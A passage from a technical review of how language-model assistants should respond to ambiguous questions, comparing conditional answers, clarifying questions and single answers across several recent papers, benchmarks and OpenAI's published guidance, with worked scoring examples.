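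The accuracy figures are a fairer comparison, but they also give little support to conditional answers. Always giving a conditional answer raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points over a single answer. If the nine combinations of penalties came up equally often, the scores imply that conditional answers on AmbigQA averaged about 32 words, 25 more than single answers. Even at the lowest penalty, those extra words would lower the score by about 2.5 points, more than the accuracy they added.

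The model is probably part of the reason. With an accuracy of 14, it rarely answers correctly under any reading, so listing several readings mostly adds wrong answers. This does not explain the result on PACIFIC, where the assistant was given the report and asking helped far more than listing. Berant and colleagues suggest that the untrained model was better at asking good questions than at writing good conditional answers. These results are therefore weak evidence about conditional answers from a stronger model.

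Unnecessary branches take time to read and, at least with a small model, can also lower accuracy on clear questions. Always giving a conditional answer reduced accuracy on these questions from 71.5 to 63.3 on PACIFIC and from 35.6 to 33.8 on AmbigQA.

The trained model had the best accuracy and score on both datasets, but some of the gain came from learning the expected format. Training the model on only good single answers raised its AmbigQA accuracy from 14.3 to 16.4, a larger gain than it got from always giving conditional answers. The trained model also responded to 26% of AmbigQA's clear questions with a clarifying question, and to 40% of the ambiguous ones. The reported 95% intervals are narrow, about 0.3 points either side on AmbigQA, but they come from thousands of simulated conversations about only about 250 ambiguous questions.

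Training led the model to ask fewer clarifying questions overall when the penalty for asking was higher, and to give fewer conditional answers when the penalty per word was higher. It was much worse at choosing which questions called for a conditional answer. When raising the penalty per word from 0.1 to 5 should have changed whether it gave one, it made the right change only 9% of the time on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. For clarifying questions, the figures were 45% and 62%.

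Two stronger models also responded poorly to the stated penalties without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often when they were penalized, 50% of the time with a 20-point penalty compared with 24% with none. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction but gave far too many conditional answers for the penalties it was given, 67% of the time at 0.1 points per word and 58% at 5 points per word. On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, it was more accurate than the trained Gemma (30.6 compared with 19.9) but scored lower after penalties (−19.9 compared with 6.6).

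Su and Cardie found nearly the opposite, that models given an ordinary question usually just answer it. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, because Berant and colleagues listed a conditional answer among the permitted replies, while Su and Cardie asked for direct answers.

### What the simulated user leaves out

The simulator has the intended reading and instructions to pick the matching part of a conditional answer, so the answer's only disadvantage is its length. The simulator is not supposed to stop after the first branch or take the wrong one, and it never encounters an unfamiliar condition. Real readers do all three, so the setup overstates how well conditional answers work.

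It also makes clarifying questions look more effective than they are, because the simulator can always answer them. It is told not to reveal the full reading, but it can consult that reading when it replies. Real users cannot always answer, as with the question of Louisville's vacated title. In the invented example, suppose that users who cannot answer get the single answer, which has an expected accuracy of 70. If more than about 11% of users cannot answer, asking is less accurate than giving the conditional answer, even before counting any other drawbacks of asking. Those users might also struggle to choose a branch of the conditional answer, but they would at least see the options.

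Single answers probably look worse than they should, because Berant and colleagues treated all the listed readings of a question as equally likely. They first removed questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash and the human annotators disagreed about, which should have removed some implausible readings, but any rare reading that remained counted as much as the obvious one. For example, if the *Harry Potter* question was kept, half the simulated users would have wanted the date of the London premiere.

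F1 is also a crude measure, because it gives credit to answers that match only some of the expected words. One test question asks when Frontier, a telephone company, took over Verizon's business in California, and the expected answer is 1 April 2016. Berant and colleagues present the trained model's conversation as an example of a good clarifying question leading to a better answer. The clarifying question was sensible, but the model then answered 1 April 2017, which is wrong by a year but still scores 67 out of 100 because the day and month match.

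Another of their examples shows how much the wording of a question matters. A table in PACIFIC has two entries called "Transition costs and project assets", in different categories, and the user asks in which year the amount was below 100 million. The trained model asked which category the user meant, then correctly answered 2020. The untrained model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", got no useful information, and answered 2018. A fixed penalty per question would be the same for both, although only the first question helped.

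### Asking only when the reply could change

Berant and colleagues train a model to make the choice by habit. Value-of-information methods estimate it afresh for each question. They compare how well the system expects to do now with how well it expects to do after hearing the user's answer, and ask only if the improvement exceeds the cost of asking:

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[V(b_m)\big] - c > V(b).$$

Here $b$ is the system's current estimate of what the user means, $b_m$ is its estimate after the user gives answer $m$, $V$ is the expected value of the best reply under an estimate, and $c$ is the penalty for asking the question and having the user answer it.

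Suppose 60% of the people who mention Georgia mean the country and 40% mean the US state. If someone asks for the capital, the best single answer is right 60% of the time, and asking which Georgia they mean would raise this to 100%. Asking is worthwhile if this 40-point gain outweighs the burden of an extra exchange. If someone asks whether Georgia is in the northern hemisphere, the answer is yes for both, so asking which one they mean would gain nothing. A method that scores clarifying questions only by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning would give this one the same score in both cases.

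*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then generates clarifying questions, simulates the user's answer to each question under each meaning, updates the weights and scores the best reply it could give afterwards. If the best question scores higher than replying now, the method sends it to the user. The method needs no training, but each decision takes many model calls, which would be hard to justify for a question like the Louisville one.

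On ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR's plans met 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and it beat a version that always asked by about 6 percentage points. On CondAmbigQA, it gave better answers with fewer questions than the other methods. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so longer thinking is not a substitute for explicitly comparing the options.

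Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, if the system considers enough possible replies, the information it gains from asking a question never lowers its expected result. Only the burden of asking can make it a bad idea. This may not hold if the system misinterprets the user's reply. Always asking lowered the accuracy of Berant and colleagues' untrained model from 35.6 to 31.9 on the clear questions in AmbigQA.

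*Value of Information* (2026), by Dong, Hu and colleagues, presents a method that estimates the expected value of each possible action before deciding whether to ask. Berant and colleagues describe it as similar to their own prompt, which has the model reason about the value of each option, but say their prompt requires fewer assumptions about which questions and answers are possible. Their prompt did better than stating the prices alone but worse than training.

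REVOIR chooses between asking and acting, and has no separate option for a conditional answer. One of its candidate replies could still cover several readings, but the CondAmbigQA test compares the final reply with the answer to the one reading the user has in mind. Answering other readings as well would probably lower the score.

REVOIR also accounts for the chance that the user corrects a bad reply. Corrections take less effort overall than clarifying questions when they are equally laborious, because only users whose question the system misread have to make them. Suppose the system's best guess is right 70% of the time, and answering a clarifying question and correcting a mistake each take 5 points off the score. Asking everyone scores 95, while guessing and waiting for corrections scores 98.5 because only 30% of users have to make one. In the variant of the test that allowed corrections,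 REVOIR often calculated that asking had no benefit.

This depends on users noticing the mistake. With the same numbers, guessing beats asking only if users catch at least 88% of misreadings. That may be realistic when an agent has put the wrong cup on the table. It seems unlikely when someone asks how many titles Louisville has and hears "three", since nothing in the reply suggests another reading. The simulated users in these tests know what they mean and correct the assistant on that basis. A stated assumption or a conditional answer makes corrections more likely.

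### Developers' written guidance

OpenAI's advice to developers makes similar trade-offs without calculating them. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) suggests different instructions for different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Suggested instruction for an ambiguous request |
|---|---|
| General use | Point out the ambiguity, then either ask one to three clarifying questions or give two or three plausible interpretations with labelled assumptions |
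| Web research | Do not ask; cover every plausible intent in breadth and depth |
| Interface design | Choose the simplest valid interpretation |
| Legal, financial and safety-sensitive answers | Check the draft for unstated assumptions and state them |

The general instruction presents questions and conditional answers as alternatives but gives no rule for choosing between them. The special cases fit fairly well with weighing the burden of extra text against the harm of a wrong guess. Someone who orders a research report expects to read a lot, so extra words are little burden. A designer can immediately see that a button is in the wrong place and ask for a change, so a wrong guess does little harm.

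The research instruction can still make an answer much longer than the reader needs. The guide's sample prompt tells the model to state its best guess and, if several intents are about equally likely, to write a full, long answer for each. With three such intents, two-thirds of a long report would answer questions the reader did not ask. The guide also suggests a limit of two sentences for simple yes-or-no questions, which leaves little room for three interpretations with their assumptions. The two instructions can therefore conflict if a developer copies both into one prompt.

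The advice is a year old. By July 2026, OpenAI's documentation had prompting guides for models up to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026).

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Its wording has moved from asking questions towards stating assumptions as well. The first version, in 2024, had the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). By February 2025, the heading was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). This was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). A request for one-line replies might therefore be enough for a model to leave out its assumptions.

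The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it says that a model facing an ambiguous question should address all the possible meanings if it can, and seek clarification as needed. This comes closer to recommending a conditional answer than the headings of earlier versions did. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a related rule about memory and other context. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

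The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Su and Cardie's finding that OpenAI's models almost never asked for clarification is consistent with this, though they tested older models.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A model trained with that emphasis has to judge more for itself whether a vague request calls for a question.

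### Circumstances that favour each reply

The number of readings matters because each one makes a conditional answer longer, while a clarifying question does not get much longer. Suppose all readings are equally likely, and each branch of the conditional answer is correct and takes 10 words. Suppose also that we deduct 1 point per word and 20 points for a clarifying question, which always reveals the intended reading.

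| Number of readings | Single answer | Conditional answer | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 23 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | 70 |
| 6 | 7 | 40 | 70 |

With these values, a conditional answer is better than a question for two readings, equal for three and worse for more. But one question can rarely settle which of six readings is meant, so it may be more practical to ask about the biggest difference and give a short conditional answer about the rest.

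Readings are seldom equally likely. If 90% of askers mean one thing and 10% another, the single answer and the conditional answer both score 80 under this scoring. A single answer that states its assumption can score slightly higher. Suppose stating the assumption adds five words, and everyone in the 10% notices it and asks again, which loses 20 points and requires another 10-word answer. The score is then 82. Berant and colleagues did not include this option, though it suits the very common case of one obvious reading and one unusual one.

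Earlier information about the user can reduce the number of readings. Someone who has said they live in Tbilisi probably means the country when they ask about Georgia. But this is an inference, and KIberblick reports that under the new Spec, models should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. "The capital of the country of Georgia is Tbilisi" is only a few words longer than "Tbilisi" and lets the user spot a wrong inference.

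Higher stakes make the penalties for words and questions matter less. In the first example, which deducted 2 points per word and 40 per question, the single answer was best. If being right matters ten times as much, the single answer scores 680, the conditional answer 890 and the clarifying question 920. Asking is also better for a medicine whose dose depends on age, because everyone knows the patient's age and a tired parent can't misread the adult dose if the reply gives only the child's. If the user may not come back to answer, a conditional answer is safer than a question.

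Berant and colleagues point out that giving several interpretations can be cumbersome on a small screen or in speech, while desktop users may dislike a lot of back-and-forth. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 30-word reply takes 12 seconds, and the listener cannot skip to the relevant branch. Answering a question back with "men's" takes under a second. Long answers are therefore more of a burden in speech, and questions less of one. The reverse is true of email, or of an agent that works overnight, where a question at midnight may hold up the work until morning.

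Conditional answers work for requests for information because the system can give two answers at once, but it cannot both delete a folder and keep it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant could ask first, describe what it would do under each reading and wait, or move the files to a new folder and say where they are. The last option acts on an assumption and tells the user, which is acceptable because the user can undo it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI has told its agents since September 2025 to prefer reversible approaches and to disclose irreversible actions.

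Some actions cannot be made reversible. KIberblick describes an example from the new Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically. If the bank details on a bill have changed, the agent asks before it pays. The change may be routine, and most of these questions will probably be unnecessary, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

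## Finding the readings and answering each one

A conditional answer needs a list of readings and a correct answer for each one. A system can get the readings by prompting a model to list them, taking them from retrieved documents, or training a model to find them.

### Listing the readings with a prompt

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) prompt a model to think the question through and then give up to five readings, with an answer under each. A clear question should get only one reading. Each reading should be a precise rewording of the question that makes sense on its own, and different readings should lead to meaningfully different answers.

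One of their examples is a request to a film database: "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. In SQL, the usual database language, the queries for the two readings differ only by a pair of brackets.

| Reading | Filter in the query |
|---|---|
| The budget applies to both genres | `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` |
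| The budget applies only to thrillers | `genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20` |

SQL applies AND before OR, so the query without brackets returns every horror film, whatever it cost. A user who cannot read SQL needs each reading explained in words to choose between the queries.

Prompted models often miss one of the readings. Saparina and Lapata tested them on Ambrosia, a dataset of database questions in which ambiguous questions have 2.3 valid queries on average. Recall is the share of valid queries that a model finds, and full coverage is the share of questions for which it finds all of them. Qwen3 235B, a large open model, had a recall of 46.2% and full coverage of 18.3%. GPT-5.4, from 2026, had full coverage of 8.4% at its lowest reasoning effort and 16.0% at its highest. Some of these failures were probably badly written queries rather than missed readings, since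 GPT-5.4 also failed to produce the right query for 16% to 22% of clear questions.

The same prompt worked better on Abg-CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, each asked partway through a conversation. The 4B version of Qwen3, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, had full coverage of 45.5%, and the best 235B version had 50.4%. But at least half of these models' answers to ambiguous questions were invalid.

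Asking for a list of answers works better than pooling ten separate answers. On Abg-CoQA, the 4B model reached full coverage of 35.8% when one prompt asked for all the answers, compared with 18.7% when separate answers were pooled. On Ambrosia, the figures were 2.3% and 0%. When answering separately, the model tended to choose the same reading every time. In a list, it writes each new reading after the earlier ones, which makes a repeat less likely. Without the instruction to work through the question first, the list's full coverage on Abg-CoQA fell to 14.6%.

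### Taking the conditions from documents

A model may not detect that a question has several answers, but a document often shows them. For example, the answer to "When did the US leave the gold standard?" could be 1933, when the government stopped exchanging dollars for gold at home, 1968, when it dropped the legal requirement to hold gold reserves against the currency, or 1971, when President Nixon ended conversion for other countries. An encyclopedia article would describe all three stages.

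This question comes from *CondAmbigQA*, a dataset of 2,000 questions with branching answers. Its team started from ASQA and used GPT-4o to remove questions whose ambiguity made no meaningful difference to the answer. GPT-4o then drafted the branches from Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Six annotators checked the drafts and sent back any that needed work. They accepted 40% of the first drafts unchanged, and 85% after two more rounds of feedback. The whole dataset took about 150 hours, or under five minutes per question, which seems quick for checking several branches against their sources.

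Each branch has a condition, an answer and citations to the passages that support it. Some conditions don't distinguish one answer from another. For the question of when the sitcom *Last Man Standing* started, the two answers are 11 October 2011 on ABC and 28 September 2018 on Fox, which revived it. The condition for the ABC date is that the show aired on both networks, premiered on ABC in 2011 and moved to Fox in 2018. This background is true whichever date the reader wants. "If you mean the original ABC premiere" would identify the branch. The drafting prompt's instruction to give "necessary background information or assumptions" may explain the problem.

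Each model tested receives the question and the passages, and writes the conditions, answers and citations. A judge model then compares the conditions and answers with the reference versions and scores each from 0 to 1. On 20 examples, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for conditions and 0.83 for answers. The citation score is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the reference, so a model that cites only one passage can get full marks if the reference cites it too. The benchmark also counts branches. On average, GPT-4o gave 0.17 too few per question, while GLM4-Plus, another commercial model, gave about one too many.

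The main experiment compares answer scores in three settings, all with the same passages.

| Model | Answers without conditions | Finds conditions, then answers | Answers with reference conditions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-Plus | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Average of eight models | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The abstract gives average gains of 11.75% and 7.15%. These are points on a 100-point scale, and the relative gain from having models find conditions is about 60%. An earlier draft of *CondAmbigQA*, which used 200 questions, reported gains of 20% and 5%.

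The gain from finding conditions is hard to interpret because the comparison is uneven. The prompt without conditions only told models to answer the question, yet the judge penalised omissions heavily. A correct single answer therefore lost marks for leaving out readings the model had not been asked to cover. In a fairer baseline, models would be told to give every plausible answer but not the conditions. GPT-4o's lead is also suspect, because GPT-4o drafted the references. This may be why supplying the reference conditions raised its score by only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for GLM4-Plus.

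The team also reports that conditions help when models have no passages to read. But in that test, all eight models' scores with conditions are identical to their scores in the main experiment, where they had the passages. The test therefore seems to compare answers written without passages to answers written with them, so it provides little evidence about the effect of conditions.

Conditions drawn from documents can still be unhelpful. For "Which is bigger, Kansas City or St. Louis?", the answer is St. Louis by metropolitan area and Kansas City by population within the city limits. Gemma2, a small model from Google, offered a condition about the influence of both cities in their metropolitan areas, which does not help decide which is bigger. DeepSeek-R1 7B chose a sensible condition but wrongly said that Kansas City has the larger metropolitan area. If the search returns passages about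 only one reading, as Su and Cardie's results suggest it might, the model has no source for the others. CondAmbigQA cannot measure this problem well because its reference answers come from the same retrieved passages.

### Training a model to cover the readings

IntentRL, Saparina and Lapata's proposed training method, needs only the correct answers to each question, so nobody has to write out the readings. The model, Qwen3 4B, writes 16 replies to each training question using the listing prompt. A program scores the replies, and the scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

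To score a reply, the program compares each of the model's answers with each correct answer. For database questions, the similarity is 1 if both queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For conversational questions, it depends on how many words the answers share. The program then pairs the two sets of answers one to one, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total similarity. If a reply to the Louisville question gives "two" in two separate branches, only one of them can match the correct answer "two", so the repetition doesn't raise the score.

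The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $P$ is the set of answers in the reply and $M$ is the best pairing, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M}\text{sim}(p,a), \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,a)\in M}\text{sim}(p,a).$$

The reward is recall for ambiguous questions and precision for clear ones. A reply that covers two of the three valid answers to an ambiguous question about Louisville scores 0.67, however many wrong answers it adds. If the question is clear, such as how many men's titles the NCAA recognises, a reply with the right answer and two spurious branches scores 0.33.

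| Task | Model | Recall | Precision | Full coverage | Precision on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database (Ambrosia) | Qwen3 235B, prompted | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 | 57.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted | 50.3 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 53.8 |
| | Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct branches | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| | Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Conversation (Abg-CoQA) | Qwen3 4B, prompted | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
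| | Qwen3 235B with long reasoning, prompted | 66.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| | Qwen3 4B, trained to copy correct answers | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 | 70.6 |
| | Qwen3 4B, IntentRL | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 40.7 |

The database results are impressive for such a small model, but part of the gain is probably specific to Ambrosia. On AmbiQT, which has more complex databases and which IntentRL had not trained on, IntentRL's full coverage was 49.1%, compared with 38.2% for the prompted 235B model. Its lead was 11 points, down from 56 on Ambrosia, and the larger model was more precise. Training on Ambrosia may have taught the smaller model which columns that dataset expects in a result, as well as how to find readings.

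Training barely changed precision on clear conversational questions, from 40.6% to 40.7%. The model found the right answer to 90.9% of these questions but usually gave at least one other answer as well. Saparina and Lapata argue that for safety-critical uses, extra plausible readings are better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. This is reasonable if the extra answers are true under some reading, but many may be false under any reading.

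The rewards and the mix of training questions probably explain much of this. A single correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the question has one valid answer and 0.5 if it has two, while giving two branches earns 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. A model that cannot distinguish the cases therefore gets a higher average reward by giving two branches whenever the question is more likely than not to be ambiguous. Only 11% of the Abg-CoQA training questions are ambiguous, but Saparina and Lapata repeated those until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. When they left the mix unchanged, precision on clear questions doubled to 82.1% and full coverage of ambiguous ones fell from 61.0% to 15.5%. Neither mix suits a chatbot well, and a developer could try ratios in between.

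Some of the "ambiguous" questions in Abg-CoQA also don't need a conditional answer. In one conversation about Silesia, a region of Central Europe, the user asks when Bohemia ruled there, then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The valid answers are Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire. All three can be true under the same reading, so the question isn't ambiguous by Lee and colleagues' test. A list of rulers with dates would serve the user better than a set of interpretations.

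IntentRL does not give the model new facts either. On AmbigQA, where the model had to answer from memory, training raised its score only from 6.3 to 13.6 out of 100. Saparina and Lapata suggest combining the method with retrieval, which would let retrieved documents supply the facts.

### The comparison with clarifying questions

Saparina and Lapata also compare IntentRL with ACT, a method from *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) for training a model to ask clarifying questions. For each turn in a set of example conversations, ACT pairs the correct reply with one that takes the wrong action, such as answering when the model should ask a question. The model then writes its own reply. If that reply takes the wrong action, it replaces the bad example. Otherwise, a user simulator continues the conversation until the model answers, and the whole exchange becomes a good or bad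 example depending on whether the final answer is close enough to the correct one. Training makes the model more likely to produce the good examples and less likely to produce the bad ones.

ACT teaches the model both to ask a clarifying question and to use the user's reply. On PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial reports, a model trained with ACT on 50 conversations scored 57.2 on answers that followed a clarifying question, compared with 43.5 for a model given ordinary training on the same conversations.

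On Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's answers averaged 83.0% similarity to the correct ones, compared with 75.1% for ACT. Saparina and Lapata take this to suggest that listing readings at the start can work better than asking. The comparison is only weak evidence for that, because ACT used Zephyr 7B, which builds on a 2023 model, while IntentRL used a version of Qwen3 from 2025. Chen and colleagues also designed ACT for small amounts of data (at most 250 conversations in their PACIFIC tests), whereas IntentRL had about 6,500 Abg-CoQA questions to train on. The similarity score also doesn't account for the effort of finding the right branch or the extra turn that a clarifying question takes.

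An experiment in the paper's appendix is fairer because the same model writes both the conditional answers and the clarifying questions. The model lists the readings and then asks a clarifying question. A larger model writes every reply a user might give, and the first model answers each one. Saparina and Lapata pool these answers and score them the same way as the branches of a conditional answer.

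| Task | Reply | Recall | Precision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Conditional answer | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 |
| | Clarifying question | 73.1 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
| Database | Conditional answer | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 |
| | Clarifying question | 76.2 | 75.0 | 63.4 |

When the same model is used for both, the conditional answer beats asking a clarifying question by only 5 or 6 points of recall, and it is slightly less precise on conversational questions. Even this comparison is biased towards the conditional answer, because IntentRL had trained the model to give conditional answers and the model had no training in asking. Recall is also the same whether the user receives only the right answer or has to find it among five.

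The quality of the readings mattered more than the type of reply. When the untrained model asked the clarifying questions about databases, full coverage was 6.1% with its own list of readings and 59.5% with IntentRL's list. A developer who prefers clarifying questions could still use IntentRL to find out what to ask about. In most of the ambiguous examples in *PRACTIQ* (2025), a dataset of conversations about databases, the assistant asks a question, but in some it immediately writes a query that allows for several readings.

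### Faults inside the branches

Writing out the readings has little effect on coverage. A version of IntentRL that gave only the answers had full coverage of 61.8% on conversational questions and 71.8% on database questions, compared with 61.0% and 74.1% for the version that also gave the readings. But the user needs the readings to know which one each answer assumes.

Saparina and Lapata had three people judge whether each reading fitted its answer, using 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, which gave 172 branches. The judges said yes 90.0% of the time for conversational questions and 91.7% for database questions. This is encouraging, since nobody had trained the model on readings. But the judges were told to accept a reading that explained a wrong answer, and they looked at one branch at a time, so their judgments do not show whether the answers were right or whether a reader could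 tell the branches apart.

The model's full reply to the film request shows why that matters. It gave five branches.

| Branch | Reading, as the model described it | What the query returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horror and thriller films with a budget of 20 million, in a single table | All horror films, plus thrillers with that budget |
| 2 | Films that are both horror and thriller, with that budget | Nothing, because it looks for one genre entry with two values |
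| 3 | Horror and thriller films with that budget, in one result set | Films of either genre with that budget |
| 4 | Films that are either horror or thriller, with that budget | All horror films, plus thrillers with that budget |
| 5 | Horror and thriller films with that budget, titles only | Films of either genre with that budget |

Both valid queries are there, so a test that compares only the results should count this as full coverage. A user would have a much harder time, because two of the queries apply the budget only to thrillers and no description includes this. Someone who wants horror films of every budget would find no branch that seems to offer them, while someone who trusts branch 1's confident but wrong description would get them anyway.

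Saparina and Lapata point out that a program could remove repeated branches by comparing their results. Here, that would cut five branches to three. But if the program kept the first branch in each set of repeats, it would keep branch 1 with its misleading description. Rewriting the description from the final query might be safer.

They found several other faults in the 60 questions. Some database readings only paraphrased the request, and some queries returned columns that the reading did not mention. Other queries did not run, even though the model had noted in a comment that a column did not exist. In conversations, the model sometimes ignored what the user had said a turn earlier, or gave a sensible reading and then answered about a different person. It also wrote "The question is ambiguous" as a reading, sometimes with "Unknown" as the answer. Such a reading takes up a branch and gives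 the user nothing to choose.

### Answers that depend on the asker's circumstances

A system can work out which facts about the asker are missing by checking each requirement against the asker's description. In ConditionalQA, the source of Ann's question about funeral payments, Sun and colleagues count a requirement as a condition only if the description leaves it open. Ann was the dead man's partner, so she meets the rule on relationships, but she did not mention arranging the funeral in the UK, so that requirement becomes a condition.

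Of the dataset's 3,427 questions, 803 have at least one answer that holds only under a condition. In one of these, someone who forgot to clean up after their dog asks how large the fine could be. The answer is £100 on the spot, or up to £1,000 if the case goes to court. A clarifying question would not help, because the owner cannot know yet whether the case will go to court, so a complete reply has to give both amounts and say when each applies.

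Sun and colleagues score the answers and conditions together. If a system gives $m$ answers and $n$ are correct, its score is

$$\frac{g}{n}\sum_i s_i\,F_i, \qquad g = \begin{cases} e^{\,1-m/n} & \text{if } m>n,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ measures how well that answer's conditions match the reference. One correct answer with two spurious ones scores at most 0.14, whereas IntentRL's reward would give it 0.33. A correct answer with entirely wrong conditions scores 0.

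People found the conditions difficult too. On questions with conditional answers, human annotators scored 74.7 for the answers alone and 48.3 when the conditions were scored too. The best model of the time scored 45.2 and 4.7 on the same measures. The annotators had seen only ten examples, and they had to select the exact paragraphs or list items that the reference used, so a sensible condition could still lose marks.

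More recent models give better answers, but conditional questions remain much harder than the rest. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) turns each policy document into a network of short facts, including exceptions and alternatives. The system follows links through the network to collect facts relevant to the question, adds passages from an ordinary text search, and asks a language model for an answer and any conditions. With GPT-4o, it scored 83.1 on yes-or-no questions and 48.9 on conditional ones. GPT-4o given just the text scored 81.8 and 48.2, so the network made little difference to either score. The main results don't score the conditions separately, so they don't show how often a correct answer came with the wrong conditions.

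Verma and colleagues noticed that 30 of the 136 yes-or-no questions in their test have more than one valid answer. Without those 30, their system's score rises to 88.7, which implies that the system scored about 63 on them. A model newer than GPT-4o might do better.

Medicine has similar questions, though the best-known facts can mislead a system. Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*, present CondMedQA, a set of 100 questions in which a fact about the patient changes the usual answer. For example, the usual scan for suspected appendicitis is a CT, but for a child it is an ultrasound. Each question states the fact, so CondMedQA tests whether a system picks the right answer for that patient, not whether it would offer several answers if the user left out the patient's age. Removing the fact from each question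 would turn most of the set into a test of conditional answers, since the data already include the usual answer.

Their method would also suit that task. It stores each medical fact with the conditions under which it holds, then has a language model mark each condition as true, false or unknown for the patient. A system that gives conditional answers could drop the facts whose conditions are false, use those whose conditions are true, and write a branch wherever an unknown condition would change the answer. The quality of the stored facts would limit the result. Three people with medical expertise reviewed 30 of the CondMedQA questions, and all three agreed on the answer's accuracy for only two-thirds of them.

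## Deciding which branches to include and how sure to sound

After a system drafts an answer to each reading of the question, it has to decide which of these branches to send. A branch helps only if the user means that reading and the answer is right. The chance of both is $p_i\,a_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of askers who mean reading $i$ and $a_i$ is the chance that the system's answer to it is right.

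Suppose a question has three readings. Of the people who ask it, 60% mean the first, 30% the second and 10% the third. The system's answers are right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. (Accuracy will often fall along with popularity, since people write less about rare readings.)

| Branches included | Users who get a right answer to their reading | Expected false statements in the reply |
|---|---|---|
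| First only | 54% | 0.1 |
| First and second | 78% | 0.3 |
| All three | 83% | 0.8 |

The second branch serves another 24% of users and adds 0.2 false statements per answer. The third serves another 5% and adds 0.5, or ten false statements for every extra user it serves. So it can be worth leaving out a branch even if some users mean that reading.

How much the false statements matter depends on how people read the reply. Someone who reads all of it and passes it on may repeat any error in it, while someone who reads only their own branch sees only the errors there. When people read only their own branch, counting what happens to each user is more useful than counting false statements.

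| Reply | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer to their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no condition | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| First branch with its condition | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| First and second branches | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| All three branches | 83% | 17% | 0% |

The table assumes that the readings have different answers and that everyone notices the conditions. Adding a condition to the single answer makes the largest change and takes only a few words. With it, 40% of users learn that the answer is not for them. The third branch gives a right answer to half of the 10% who would otherwise have had none, and a wrong answer to the other half.

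Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm of a wrong answer. Let a right answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer $-h$, and let $c$ be the cost to all readers of the extra words. A branch is then worth including if

$$p_i\,\big[a_i - h(1-a_i)\big] > c.$$

The share of people who mean a given reading, $p_i$, matters only because everyone else has to read past that branch. If reading past it took no effort, $p_i$ would drop out and the branch would need only $a_i > h/(1+h)$. With $h = 1$, the answer has to be right more than half the time, so the third branch just breaks even. With $h = 4$, it has to be right more than 80% of the time, so the second branch just breaks even.

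The system can also name a reading without answering it, as in "This is for the men's team; I don't have reliable figures for the women's." That warns people who meant the women's team without giving them a false answer. It is particularly useful when a wrong answer to a rare reading would be dangerous. Suppose 5% of people who ask about a medicine want the dose for a child, and giving a child the adult dose is 50 times as bad as leaving an adult without an answer. The possible harm to the children (0.05 × 50 = 2.5) then outweighs the harm of leaving all the adults without an answer (0.95). A system that is unsure of the child's dose should still say that the dose it gives is for an adult.

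### Answering only above a threshold

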